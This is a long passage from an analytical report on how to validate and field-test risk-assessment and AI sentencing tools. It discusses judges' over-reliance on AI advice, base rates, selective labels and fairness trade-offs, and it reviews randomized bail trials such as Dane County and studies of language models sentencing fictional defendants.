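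Written reasons may further weaken the protection that expertise gives. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online volunteers on questions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the volunteers 75.5%. When it added written reasoning, the groups' error rates no longer differed significantly.

Experience should help judges to the extent that it has taught them to recognise wrong predictions. It is doubtful that it has, because judges may never learn what happened to the people in their past cases, whereas radiologists can often learn from a biopsy whether a diagnosis was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi criticise laboratory studies for telling participants immediately whether their predictions were correct, which no court can do, and for showing them the same few relevant facts in every case. Real case files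 are longer and messier, so errors may be harder to find in them.

However, a courtroom, unlike these experiments, has a defence lawyer who is paid to find mistakes. The burglar knows whether he missed a court date, and his lawyer has a strong reason to point out an error. The laboratory results on factual errors would carry over only if lawyers missed the errors too, perhaps because nobody showed them the recorded answers or because the case ended in a quick plea deal.

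Lawyers are less likely to stop a judge from following a bad recommendation about the sentence itself. Nobody can fill in the table of appropriate reliance for a recommendation of "18 months", because there is no correct answer to check it against. Experiments can show whether judges notice a false entry, an arithmetic mistake or a poor prediction, and whether their sentences move towards a proposed number, but not whether following that number was right.

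### What judges know and what training does

In the survey of 85 Virginia judges, eight in ten called themselves "familiar" or "very familiar" with the state's risk tool, but *Judging Risk* describes an "almost complete lack of judicial training on the subject". The survey did not test whether the judges understood the tool, and the misconceptions Pruss found among Pennsylvania judges are a reason to doubt such self-assessments.

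An earlier survey by Chanenson and Hyatt covered a small, unrepresentative sample of 137 judges in 37 states. Many knew about risk assessment but thought their own judgement was more accurate, contrary to most research on prediction. There is less evidence about lawyers. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that people working in courts hold mixed opinions of pretrial scores, but these opinions don't show whether they understand what the scores measure.

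An Illinois Supreme Court justice called for better training after Chicago judges largely disregarded a new bail tool, but whether training helps depends on what it covers. In the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, people selecting job applicants checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly when they were told it could make mistakes, but not when their personal responsibility was stressed. Non-experts who received information about the field relied less on wrong predictions. Feedback on how well people's trust matched the system's reliability made no difference.

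A little knowledge of AI may even be harmful. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people who knew almost nothing about AI tended to avoid it, people with moderate knowledge over-relied on it most, and people with extensive knowledge struck the best balance between the two. They compared different people and did not train anyone, so the study doesn't prove that a short course would make judges more trusting. It does suggest that an hour spent on the particular tool's known mistakes would be more useful than a general introduction to AI.

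The randomised trial in Pakistan trained sitting judges but did not count how many of JudgeGPT's errors they caught. Another experiment could do that fairly cheaply. *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020) tested how risk information affected real judges' sentencing decisions. It assigned the judges' materials at random, according to Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice*. A similar study could train half of the judges and then give all of them the burglar's file containing another man's missed court date.

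## Checking a tool against past cases

Retrospective validation means looking up what happened to people whom courts sentenced years ago, to find out how often those with a given score reoffended. It is called local validation if the cases come from the place where judges will use the tool. A trained judge may notice that a missed court date in a burglar's file belongs to another man, but can't learn from that file how often people with the burglar's score reoffend.

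### How a local validation works

Suppose a county wants to check the invented three-item instrument before its judges see any scores. An analyst draws 1,000 people at random from everyone the county's courts sentenced in 2021. A colleague who doesn't know what these people did after sentencing answers the tool's three items for each person, using only what the file contained on the day of sentencing. Someone who knows a man later robbed a shop may be quicker to decide he was out of work. The analyst then runs the tool, searches police and court records for each person's first two years in the community, and compares the tool's estimates with the outcomes.

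The results should include the AUC, the actual reoffending rate at each score, and the false positives and false negatives at the cut-off that judges will see. The analyst then repeats the calculations separately for men and women, and for different ages and ethnic groups. Estimates for small groups are less precise. If only 40 women in the sample have high scores and 20 of them reoffend, the underlying rate could plausibly be anything from 35% to 65%.

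The error rates matter most when the outcome is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) examines tools that warn of violence before trial, when only 2% to 5% of defendants in most American jurisdictions are rearrested for a violent felony. If 30 of 1,000 defendants will be rearrested for one, and a tool flags half of those 30 and a tenth of the other 970, it gives 15 correct warnings and 97 false ones. Only 13% of its 112 warnings are correct.

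The likelihood ratio in this example is 5, because the tool flags 50% of the people who will be rearrested and 10% of the rest. The share of correct warnings follows from that ratio and the base rate, which is how common the outcome is:

share correct = 1 / (1 + ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (1 / likelihood ratio))

At a base rate of 3%, the likelihood ratio would have to reach about 32 for half the warnings to be right. Pollanen puts current tools at roughly 2 to 6. A tool's AUC does not show what share of its warnings are right.

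A warning that is right 13% of the time is still informative, because flagged defendants are more than four times as dangerous as the average defendant. Warnings are also correct more often where violence is more common. In Broward County, where 17.3% of the people in the COMPAS data had a violent rearrest, just under half of the warnings would be correct at Pollanen's estimated ratio of 4.3.

### What validation studies of sentencing tools have found

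Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, collected 36 validation studies covering nearly 600,000 people in seven countries. They relied mainly on the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no authors who had developed the tool. The AUC range of 0.57 to 0.75 that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report comes from these studies. Smaller studies tended to report better results, as did studies that a tool's own developers had helped to write. (Fazel himself developed OxRec, a rival to these tools.)

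Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for Static-99, a tool for people convicted of sexual offences. In one study, the tool predicted 190 reoffenders for every 100 observed, so a judge might have seen a predicted rate of 38% when the actual rate was 20%. In the other, it predicted 130 for every 100 observed, though the margin of error included perfect calibration.

The quality of the research was also poor. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 main studies at high risk of bias, partly because of unsuitable statistical methods. They found no study of Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment that met their criteria, although courts across the state had used it for more than 18 years when the search ended.

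### Why good results may not carry over

The same tool can perform differently from one study to the next. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, one of the most widely used instruments, had AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69 in the six large independent studies. Some of that spread comes from differences in research methods, but performance also depends on where a tool is used. When OxRec moved from Sweden to the Netherlands, its AUC fell and it greatly overestimated reoffending.

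Suppose half of the people with three points reoffend in the county where the makers built our invented tool, but only a third do in a county with more jobs and better drug treatment. The tool may rank people equally well in both counties, but its estimate of 50% is too high in the second. The second county can recalibrate the tool by replacing 50% with 33%. That corrects the probability, but as Pollanen proves, rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot make the tool better at telling reoffenders from others.

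Studies also count different things as reoffending. Some of those in Fazel and colleagues' review counted any arrest within a year, while one counted violent reoffending over ten years. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a rule for RisCanvi, a Spanish prison tool, under which reoffending means a return to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. A court can't use any of these measures to find out whether a burglar will burgle again within two years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not establish which instruments predict best, or how they would perform outside the places where researchers studied them.

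### Missing outcomes for people in prison

In a local validation, the analyst needs to see how people behaved in the community, but judges decided who would be there. This is called the selective labels problem, and a larger sample won't solve it.

Suppose a tool correctly estimates that 50% of people with three points would reoffend if they stayed free. Of 200 such people, judges imprison 100, mostly those who worried them for reasons the tool doesn't record, such as threats made in the courtroom. Sixty of those 100 would have reoffended, and 40 of the 100 who stay free do. An analyst who sees only the 40% rate among those freed wrongly concludes that the tool's estimate is too high. If the judges' worries had been groundless, 50 of the people freed would have reoffended, and the analyst would have reached the right conclusion. The records don't show whether the worries were justified.

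Evaluators often take the shortcut of assuming that people in prison would have behaved like free people with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac made this assumption when they simulated strict use of Virginia's tool. It holds only if judges know nothing useful beyond the score. Developers also face missing outcomes when they build a tool, because earlier bail decisions "censor the outcomes that risk-assessment instruments are designed to predict" (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

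Most prisoners are eventually released, and an analyst can follow them from that day. But their records after release don't show what they would have done on probation. A man sentenced at 22 and released at 27 is five years older, and prison may have changed him for better or worse.

### Using the differences between judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly solved the problem for bail cases. Courts had assigned the cases more or less at random, so each judge saw similar defendants, but some judges released many more people than others. A lenient judge's cases could therefore show what would have happened if some of the people whom a strict judge jailed had been released.

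*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls one version of this method "contraction". Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 fail, meaning they miss court or commit a crime. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 120 fail. To test an algorithm, researchers start with the lenient judge's 900 because they know those defendants' outcomes and don't have to guess how anyone in jail would have behaved. They remove the 200 with the highest predicted risk, as if the algorithm had jailed them, and count the failures among the remaining 700. If there are 96, the algorithm has 20% fewer failures than the strict judge at the same release rate.

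The method can test only an algorithm that is stricter than the most lenient judge. It cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom every judge would jail. For those defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions.

In one simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. The gains were possible because judges were poor at ranking defendants by risk. They released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk, and stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk instead of the next riskiest. Judges seem to have given too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and jailing low-risk people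 accused of serious ones.

In these figures, "crime" mostly means failing to appear in court. The algorithm was also a machine-learning model built for the study, so the results are little guide to how well a court's existing points table would perform. And the simulation assumes that judges follow the algorithm's recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a later analysis of the same data by Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions where they made such mistakes was an improvement, but the benefit of replacing all their decisions depended on what bail was meant to achieve.

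Few sentencing courts could copy the method exactly. They would need random assignment, and in places like Virginia the lawyers have often settled the sentence before the judge sees the case.

### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Nobody has a complete record of who reoffends, so validation studies usually count arrests or convictions. Suppose 1,000 people return to each of two neighbourhoods and 300 in each commit a new crime. Police catch 60% of these offenders in the first neighbourhood and 30% in the second, so they record 180 and 90 rearrests. A tool that predicts 18% for the first group and 9% for the second would look perfectly calibrated, and a judge would conclude that people from the first neighbourhood are twice as likely to reoffend, when the true rate is 30% in both.

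*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. One response is to count only arrests for violent crimes, which police presumably pursue more evenly. This leaves much less data and may not remove the bias. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime also varies with features of the offence, including the offender's race.

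Researchers can try to work backwards from arrests to crimes. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) does this for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, by dividing the number of arrests in each group by the group's estimated chance of arrest per crime. In the example above, dividing 90 arrests by 30% gives the 300 offenders. But the chances of arrest come from national surveys of crime victims and drug users, and a county's police may behave differently. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) instead treats the amount of bias in the records as unknown and examines how much bias it would take to change a conclusion about fairness.

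Uneven policing also distorts the data a tool uses. If police record more minor offences in one neighbourhood, harmless people who live there collect more points. Pollanen shows, in a simplified model, that this lowers the highest share of warnings that can be correct for the heavily policed group, even when both groups offend equally often. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which courts record themselves. These studies are less useful to sentencing judges, however, because missed court dates are mainly a concern before trial.

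### Why error rates differ between groups

Arithmetic makes it nearly impossible for a tool to pass both of the tests in the COMPAS dispute, the journalists' comparison of false positives and Northpointe's comparison of how often a high score was right. Suppose it assesses two groups that reoffend at different rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
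| People labelled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Correct labels | 300 | 120 |
| False positives | 200 | 80 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders labelled high risk | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 40% | 10% |

A high-risk label is correct 60% of the time in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get the label in group A. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool labels more people there and makes more mistakes. Group A also has fewer people who would not reoffend, 500 instead of 800, so each of them is more likely to be mislabeled. The county could raise the cut-off for group A until the rates in the last row matched, but then the tool would miss more of that group's reoffenders.

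Pollanen credits the proof to Chouldechova, and Kleinberg and colleagues extended it to more definitions of fairness. The conflict does not arise if the groups reoffend at equal rates or if the tool never makes mistakes.

A validation report should therefore give both kinds of figure. A judge who reads "high risk" wants the label to mean the same for everyone, while a defendant who would never reoffend cares more about the chance of being wrongly labelled high risk. Most studies report only the first kind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies which found that pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial groups, apart from three studies with worse results for defendants of colour. They warn that a comparison of false positives might have given a different result. The gap in reoffending rates may also partly reflect differences in policing, in which case even the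 rows of the table that look equal may be misleading.

### Sentences with other aims

An accurate prediction doesn't determine what sentence someone should get. A shoplifter may have a 70% chance of stealing again, and a man who killed his partner may have a 3% chance of killing again, but no court would give the shoplifter the longer sentence.

This complicates any attempt to show that a tool predicts better than judges. Suppose judges imprison 40 of the 100 burglars whom a well-calibrated tool puts at 10% risk. A researcher who treats each prison sentence as a prediction of reoffending will count about 36 mistakes. But if judges imprisoned 30 of the 40 because they had broken into occupied homes at night, those 30 sentences were punishment for the crime rather than predictions of reoffending. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced it by studying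 bail, where judges were legally required to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. At sentencing, judges also consider retribution and deterrence.

### No answer key for a sentence

A tool that recommends a sentence is harder still to check, because nothing a burglar does afterwards will show that 18 months was right.

The philosopher Jesper Ryberg argues that nobody has acceptable criteria for deciding when an AI sentencing system performs better than a judge. Testing whether the system gives the same sentences as judges is unreliable because the judges' sentences may themselves be wrong. If a biased judge gives eight months where an unbiased one would have given six, this test counts a system's recommendation of six months as an error. Many scholars also think that courts generally punish too harshly, and a system that matched judges perfectly would be just as harsh.

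A better criterion is that the system's sentences should be preferable under the best ethical theory of punishment. Ryberg accepts this but thinks nobody can apply it. Philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and most theories give little guidance on how much punishment a crime should receive. Many retributivists, who hold that offenders should get what they deserve, want worse crimes to receive heavier sentences, but six months for burglary and a year for robbery would satisfy that principle, and so would five years and ten. Ryberg adds that keeping a human judge in charge doesn't help, because one still has to decide whether the judge's sentences are better with the system's advice or without it.

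The argument is convincing about close calls, such as six months against eight, but it is weaker as a reason to give up on testing. Ryberg agrees that a system which gave a life sentence for every tenth theft would plainly be faulty. People do not need a complete theory of punishment to recognise many less absurd faults, such as a sentence above the legal maximum or three months added because of the defendant's surname.

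In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), researchers at the University of Haifa asked 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude to sentence defendants in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. The researchers acknowledged that the correct sentence was unknown and used the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges typically did, which the researchers took as a sign that well-prompted models can give "more accurate sentencing decisions than human judges".

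An invented case shows why that doesn't follow. Five judges sentence the same burglar to 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months, an average of 24. Suppose courts are generally too harsh and the right sentence is 18.

| | Sentence in months | Distance from the judges' average | Distance from the right sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five judges | 12 to 36 | 7.2 (mean) | 8.4 (mean) |
| Model X | 24 | 0 | 6 |
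| Model Y | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Model Z | 18 | 6 | 0 |

All three models score better than the judges on the Haifa benchmark. Models Y and Z tie, even though Z is exactly right and Y is a year too harsh, a larger error than the judges typically make. Model X scores highest, but averaging the judges' sentences would have scored just as well.

Model X illustrates where the researchers' reasoning is right. Wherever the correct sentence lies, a system that always gives the judges' average will be at least as close to it as the judges typically are, because it avoids their scatter. This consistency would help a defendant who would otherwise have drawn the judge who gives 36 months, but the sentence would still include the six months of excess that the judges share on average. The Haifa models were close to the average but did not necessarily match it, so they might resemble X, Y or Z. Two written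 cases are also a narrow test for systems that would face thousands of messy files.

Matching real sentences has the same weakness. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study with actual court cases, found that language models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and were about as severe. This suggests that a model could help spot unusual sentences, but it doesn't show whether the usual ones are fair. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 16 language models for fairness in sentencing and found that those that predicted courts' sentences more accurately also tended to be more biased.

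## Field trials in working courts

An accurate tool may not improve a court's decisions. Suppose a judge deciding 100 cases alone would get 30 wrong, a tool would get 25 wrong, and both would be wrong in 15 of the same cases. The tool could then correct the judge in 15 cases and mislead the judge in 10. A judge who followed its advice only in those 15 cases would make 15 mistakes, one who followed it only in the other 10 would make 40, and one who ignored it would still make 30. Testing the tool on past cases would measure its 25 errors, but would not show how a judge will use its advice.

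To learn how an AI tool affects judges' sentencing decisions, researchers have to observe judges working with the tool and without it. The best way is to choose at random which cases come with the tool's advice.

### Setting up a trial

If the county sentencing the 22-year-old burglar wanted to try the invented three-item instrument, it could begin with a shadow trial. For six months, probation officers would score every defendant without showing judges the scores. The county would learn whether officers can finish the form before the hearing, whether two officers give the same person the same score, and how often a high score coincides with a lenient sentence. A shadow trial carries almost no risk for defendants, and it would have let the Dutch probation service recalculate real scores by hand before any court read one. But it can't show how judges would react to the scores, and it doesn't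 solve the selective labels problem.

In the next stage, a computer assigns each new case at random to one of two groups, and the judge sees the score only for cases in one group. With enough cases, the groups will be alike on average, even in things that no file records, such as how sorry the defendants seem. If sentences differ between the groups by more than chance would explain, showing judges the score is the likely reason.

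Comparing sentences before and after a court adopts a tool costs less than running a randomized trial but gives much weaker evidence, because courts rarely change only one thing at a time. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, list other changes that Dane County, Wisconsin, made around the time it introduced the Public Safety Assessment. The county cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, began texting people reminders of their court dates, and stopped requiring drug tests of every defendant. Researchers comparing outcomes before and after the tool's introduction could easily have attributed the effects of these changes to the tool.

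Randomising cases works less well when the same judge sees cases with and without the tool's scores. After reading 200 scores, a judge may start estimating them mentally in cases where the tool isn't used. This spill-over makes the two groups look more alike and hides part of the tool's effect. The county could randomise judges instead, as the researchers in Pakistan did with JudgeGPT, but that leaves fewer units to compare. If 20 judges sentence 100 people each, and differences between judges account for 5% of the variation in outcomes, the 2,000 cases carry about as much information as 340 independent ones.

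Before they see any results, researchers should also write down which outcomes they will count. If a tool has no effect and they test 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. In a sentencing trial, the list might include sentence length, the share of people sent to prison, and new convictions within two years of release.

The trial also needs a rule for stopping early if the tool is doing harm. Someone has to set it at the start, because checking the results repeatedly until something appears wrong raises the chance of a false alarm. Five checks, each with the usual 5% threshold, raise that chance to about 14%. Reoffending takes years to observe, so the rule would have to use quicker signals, such as a jump in prison terms or a scoring error found in a hand check.

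### One commissioner in Dane County

The trial in Dane County is the most informative so far, but it concerned bail, not sentencing. Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran the trial with the county. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. Older experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines. Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, helped to fund the research, which makes the disappointing results easier to believe.

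After an arrest, a judicial officer called a commissioner holds a hearing and chooses between two kinds of release. A signature bond requires no payment up front, while cash bail keeps the person in jail until someone deposits the money. A hearing took three to seven minutes, and the commissioner usually saw 20 to 40 people in an afternoon.

The trial randomised hearings, not people or judges. If the case number was even, the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer received a printout with the three scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation on release, derived from the scores using a separate set of local rules. If the number was odd, the software blocked printing. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence so that nobody could steer a case into one group. The court clerk usually read the number aloud, so everyone in the room could notice a mistake. Staff also calculated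 scores for the odd-numbered cases, so that half of the trial was in effect a shadow trial.

Randomisation ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The county had expected at least 3,000 hearings a year but got about 2,200 in the first, so it extended the trial by six months.

Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings, so the results mostly reflect how one official used the tool. They might have been different in a county with a more trusting or more stubborn commissioner. Hanson told the researchers, "It's the best tool I have," and when asked, said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect.

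He also used it selectively. He looked first at the score for missing court and the missed dates behind it, then at whether another case was pending, which the prosecutor did not always know. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he suspected that it came from a debate about community standards rather than from evidence. The main published analyses still compare his decisions with that recommendation.

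Hanson said that he got better over time at guessing what the hidden scores would have been, which is an example of the spill-over problem. Imai and colleagues tested for one form of it by checking whether the share of cases with printouts on one hearing day affected decisions on the next. They found no sign of this (p = 0.71), but their simulation showed that the test was likely to detect only a very large effect, multiplying the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. The test also wasn't designed to detect the slow learning that Hanson described.

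### What the printout changed

The interim analyses cover 1,891 cases, the first hearing for each person who came before the court in the first year of the trial. Imai and colleagues published the counts behind most of the table below. The agreement rates come from figures in an October 2024 draft by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
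| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Hanson's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when he had not seen it. Seeing the printout raised that rate by 5.6 percentage points, a small but statistically significant change. An agreement rate of 75% in this court therefore mostly reflects cases in which he and the formula would have reached the same answer separately.

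The printout barely changed the share of people given cash bail, but it did change which people got it. When the tool recommended cash bail, Hanson imposed it 43% of the time without the printout and 52% with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, he imposed cash bail 15% of the time without the printout and 11% with it. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so a court that only counted cash bails would have concluded that he ignored the tool.

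To judge whether these changes were improvements, researchers have to count two kinds of error. A judge may give a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, or require cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Researchers can't observe the second kind of error directly.

Random assignment gets around this problem because it makes the two groups alike, so about the same share of each would commit no new crime if given a signature bond. If the commissioner gives more of these people a signature bond in one group, he needlessly imposes cash bail on fewer of them. In the interim counts, 52.4% of people got a signature bond and committed no new crime without the printout, compared with 53.1% with it, so needless cash bail fell by 0.7 percentage points. The share who got a signature bond and committed a new crime fell by 1.1 points, from 22.4%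 to 21.3%.

Together that makes about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases, but the margin of error on this simple calculation is around 7 points either way. The method gives only the change in the error rate, because the number of needless cash bails in each group is unknown. In the published version, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used slightly updated data, adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, and also found no significant change in either kind of error or in the total.

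Their calculation assumes that the printout could affect people's behaviour only through the bail decision, which may not be quite right. Greiner and colleagues report that when a commissioner referred someone to the county's pretrial service, staff normally set the level of supervision from the tool's recommendation in even-numbered cases and used their own judgement in odd-numbered ones. If closer supervision changed anyone's behaviour, the error analysis would wrongly attribute that change to bail. The plain comparison of new crimes and missed court dates avoids this problem because it measures the combined effect of bail and supervision.

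### Results from the full trial

The 1,891 cases were about 40% of the total, which implies a full trial of roughly 4,700 cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, by Danser, Greiner and colleagues, summarised the final results in January 2024, more than six years after the first hearing.

The tool's influence on decisions is clearer in the full data. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 58% received a signature bond at hearings without the printout and 45% at hearings with it. Most of the shift was to bail of $500 or less. But 28% of people whose hearings had a printout committed a new crime, compared with 27% of the others. There was no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either.

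Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. One is that the tool did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. A shadow trial could have shown this before anyone saw a printout. Most of the outcomes would have been visible, since about three quarters of people got signature bonds.

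Their other explanation is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would behave badly on a signature bond but not with, for example, a small cash bail, so the commissioner's choice did not matter for the other 95%. If so, even a perfect tool could have changed few outcomes. Validation against past cases would never reveal this, because it tests the prediction and not whether the decision affects how people behave.

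How much of this carries over to sentencing is uncertain. A prison sentence prevents most crimes outside prison while it lasts, so a sentencing decision affects crime more directly than a $500 bail does. But a sentencing judge also weighs punishment and deterrence, has more time and more documents than a commissioner who has five minutes, and often receives a sentence that the lawyers have already negotiated. A similar trial at sentencing could easily find a larger effect or none.

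One registered trial comes a little closer, though it would test prosecutors rather than judges. *Algorithms and Legal Decisions* describes a plan to give prosecutors a defendant's risk score before they recommend a sentence. The score would come from an instrument based partly on tools used in the Czech prison system.

### The commissioner against the score and a language model

The Dane County data can also be used to compare Hanson with the tool deciding alone, although the trial was not designed for this. The tool's recommendation exists for every case, but nobody saw how the people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, which is again the difficulty. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had, consistent with the data.

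Even at its best, the tool would have imposed needless cash bail more often than Hanson did, and there was generally no significant difference in how many new crimes each would have failed to anticipate. Which did better overall depends on how bad each error is. If a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime, Hanson clearly did better. Below that ratio the data are inconclusive, though they did not favour the tool at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

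These figures are for new crimes, although Wisconsin law lets commissioners set bail only as high as necessary to bring the person back to court. The 2024 draft also reports results for missed court dates, on which the tool alone made significantly more errors in total than Hanson did with or without the printout.

The researchers then asked Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, to choose between cash bail and a signature bond for each person. It too was harsher than Hanson. It recommended substantially more needless cash bail and was not clearly better at identifying future offenders.

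This result is weak evidence about current AI. Llama 3 is more than two years old, and far stronger models have replaced it. It also received only the facts that go into the Public Safety Assessment, while Hanson had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and could question the lawyers. A newer model might not do much better with the same short list of facts, because the list gives it so little to reason about. A fair comparison would give a current model the whole file. The same method would work for this without a new trial, if the files still exist.

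### How small an effect a trial can find

A result of "no significant difference" can mean that a tool does nothing, or that the trial was too small to see what it does. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. For two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold, the number of cases they need in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

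where p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the tool. Suppose 30% of people commit a new crime without it, and the county hopes to bring that down to 25%. The top of the fraction is 0.21 + 0.1875 = 0.3975, the bottom is 0.0025, and n comes to about 1,250.

| New crime falls from 30% to | Cases needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 290 |
| 25% | 1,250 |
| 28% | 8,100 |
| 29% | 32,600 |

The Dane County analysis had about 945 cases per group, enough to detect a fall of just under six percentage points in the share of people committing new crimes. The full trial could detect a fall of nearly four points. Both could have missed smaller benefits or harms. Even a two-point fall would be worth having, because it would mean 60 fewer people committing new crimes in a county with 3,000 hearings a year.

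If bail affects only 5% of people, as estimated, a perfect tool could have reduced new crime by at most five percentage points, and 945 cases per group were too few to detect even that reliably. The interim result therefore looks even weaker, and the interim data are much more informative about Hanson's decisions than about crime.

A sentencing trial would face the same limits and take longer. If a burglar goes to prison for three years and researchers follow him for two years after release, they learn his outcome five years after the judge saw his score. Sentence lengths are available at once, and studying them takes fewer cases. If sentences typically vary by about 24 months around their average, about 1,000 cases per group are enough to detect a three-month change. A county could therefore learn quickly whether the tool was making sentences longer, but not whether longer sentences were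 better.

### Tools that arrived without a lottery

Virginia tried its sentencing tool in a few court circuits in the late 1990s before taking it statewide in 2002, which was more cautious than most places have been. A pilot can reveal forms that take too long to complete or instructions that officers misread. But if officials choose only courts that are keen to use the tool, the results may not apply elsewhere. Virginia could have introduced the tool to circuits in random order and used those still waiting as a comparison group. Even a good pilot can end too soon to detect later changes. In Virginia, the tool's influence on judges faded after the statewide launch, and Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety.

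Travis County, Texas, offers a cleaner comparison, though nobody planned it as a trial. On 14 January 2013, a date it had not announced, the county went from using no research-based risk score to scoring more than 75% of the people it booked into jail. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) compared people booked just before and just after the change, much as Stevenson and Doleac compared people on either side of Virginia's cut-off score.

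The score came from the Ohio Risk Assessment System's pretrial tool, which adds points for such things as age at arrest, past missed court dates, employment and drug abuse. Pretrial officers often used it to recommend release or detention to the judge. The use of bonds that require no money rose by 6.5%, and detention before trial fell by 8.5%. Violent crime before trial did not increase, though there were some hints that non-violent crime did.

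In Travis County, neither the rise in bonds nor the fall in detention lasted longer than two months. If the county had stopped measuring after eight weeks, officials would have kept believing that the tool was a success. Together with Virginia's experience, this is a good reason to run a trial for at least a year, even if the early results look decisive.

The method is weaker than a lottery in some ways. Something else could have changed on the same day, and later cases have no comparison group without scores. The 2018 working paper by Sloan and colleagues also lacked bond information for about 11% of defendants, although county staff believed these gaps were recording oversights unrelated to the new policy. A court that must switch everyone to a new tool at once can still learn something by picking a date, not publicizing it, and keeping good records from before and after.

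### Software that the lawyers barely used

Trials can also fail because nobody uses the tool. *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that gave public defenders software to predict a client's likely sentence. A lawyer who knows the usual range for a burglary like the one in our example can tell the client whether an offer of 18 months is a good deal. *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016), a post on the legal blog Simple Justice, included a call for a partner office for what appears to be the same project. The plan was to choose at random which defenders would receive the tool first.

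The defenders used the software so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentences. The defenders had expressed strong interest in it beforehand, and in tests it predicted sentences more accurately than they did.

In interviews, lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the software would help enough to justify the change. Some distrusted a prediction that left out things they knew about the client, even though it was more accurate than their own. Ethical questions about the algorithm's design also reduced their trust in it. These are reasonable concerns, and the reluctance to change would probably be familiar to the Pennsylvania judges who had settled habits about ordering reports.

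Low use can ruin a trial by greatly increasing the number of cases it needs. Suppose a tool would reduce prison sentences from 30% to 25% of cases if every lawyer used it, but only one in five does. The rate across the whole group then falls by one percentage point instead of five, and the trial needs 32,600 cases per group instead of 1,250. Comparing lawyers who used the tool with those who didn't would not solve this, because keen users probably differ from their colleagues in other ways.

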